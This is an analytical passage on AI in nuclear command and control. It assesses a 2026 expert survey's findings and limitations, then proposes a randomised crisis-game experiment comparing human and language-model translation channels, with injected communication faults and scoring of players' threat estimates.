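In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked people who work in the field what they expected from AI. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 complete responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government. The survey collected opinions and did not test AI or a communication channel.

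Only 42 respondents answered the optional section on nuclear weapons. Half found integrating AI into NC3 concerning, 21% viewed it positively, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and every respondent was based in the United States, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of 42, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

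The nuclear respondents worried most about accidents. When they ranked the risks, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI warnings in their top three, and 62% included automation bias under time pressure. Several said they might come to trust software whose steps an operator could trace, but not generative models such as chatbots. Their trust in current AI was limited to protective functions and fell sharply when the question was about command authority. In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that AI is being integrated into the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command and control. This goes further than Shanahan's 2025 statement that there was no evidence that any state intended direct integration.

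Of all respondents, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not control NC3 autonomously. Someone could hold both views and still accept a neural receiver in a radio link. The main NC3 question was about AI as a whole, so the 50% who were concerned may have had very different systems in mind.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran both this survey and the exercises in Geneva and Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The survey is useful evidence of what some experienced Americans fear, but its agreement with the exercises adds little independent support for their findings.

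### The missing experiment

To find out whether AI support reduces misperception, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times and change only the communication channel. Two teams would play rival nuclear states in separate rooms, using different languages. Before each game, a random draw would give each team secret instructions either to avoid war or to prepare a surprise attack. The researchers would then know what each team intended and could measure how wrong the other team was. Some games would need to include a team preparing to attack, because software that made every message sound friendlier would appear to reduce misperception if all the rivals were peaceful.

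The researchers would randomly assign each pair of teams to one of three channels. The first would have a human interpreter and an ordinary link. The second would add a language model that translates immediately and marks ambiguous phrases for the interpreter. The third would have the same model but hold back its output for as long as the interpreter normally takes. Comparing the first and third channels would show whether the model improved understanding, and comparing the second and third would show whether speed helped.

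In a random selection of games, the researchers would also introduce a fault without telling the players.

| Fault | What the researchers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Delete a reply | Whether players take silence as a sign of attack |
| Alteration | Change a deadline in a message | Whether players ask for confirmation |
| Impostor | Send a forged order or assurance | Whether players authenticate it |
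| Misunderstanding | Translate a threat to "forestall" as a promise to "warn" | Whether players check a fluent translation |

Every ten minutes, each player would privately write down the probability that the other side was preparing to attack. A standard way to score these estimates is to square the difference between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 if the other side was preparing to attack and 0 if it wasn't. An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.09 if the rival is peaceful and 0.49 if it is preparing to attack. Lower scores are better, and a jump in the score just after a fault would show how much harm the fault did. The researchers would also record nuclear alerts, delegation of launch authority and attacks.

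Nuclear use is too rare to be the main measure, because researchers would need about 430 games per channel to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% of games to 5%. Detecting a fall in nuclear alerts from 40% to 20% would take about 80 games per channel. With two players on each side, a first study comparing only the ordinary channel and the immediate AI channel would need 160 games and 640 people, slightly more than Schneider and colleagues recruited. Testing each type of fault separately would take many more games, though online play could keep the cost down.

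The game's rules should not reward escalation, because such rewards may have distorted some of the games between language models. A companion experiment could measure automation bias by giving all players the same translation but telling half that a person made it and half that a machine did. The most suitable players would be interpreters, duty officers and former officials from the countries whose languages the game uses.

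Even these players would know that nobody was going to die, so the share who launched an attack would be a poor estimate of what leaders would do. The difference between channels is more likely to carry over to a real crisis, because players in every group would face the same artificial conditions. That difference might still mislead if fear makes people rely more heavily on a machine's advice or reject it. Researchers could partly check this by giving some teams much less time than others.

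The result could be useful even if AI support helped in some games and did harm in others. Suppose it improved the average score by 0.02 when the translation was sound and worsened it by 0.10 when the translation was misleading. It would reduce misperception overall as long as fewer than one crisis in six involved a misleading translation. Engineers could compare that threshold with the model's error rate on old diplomatic messages, but they would have to allow for an opponent who chose words the model was likely to mistranslate.
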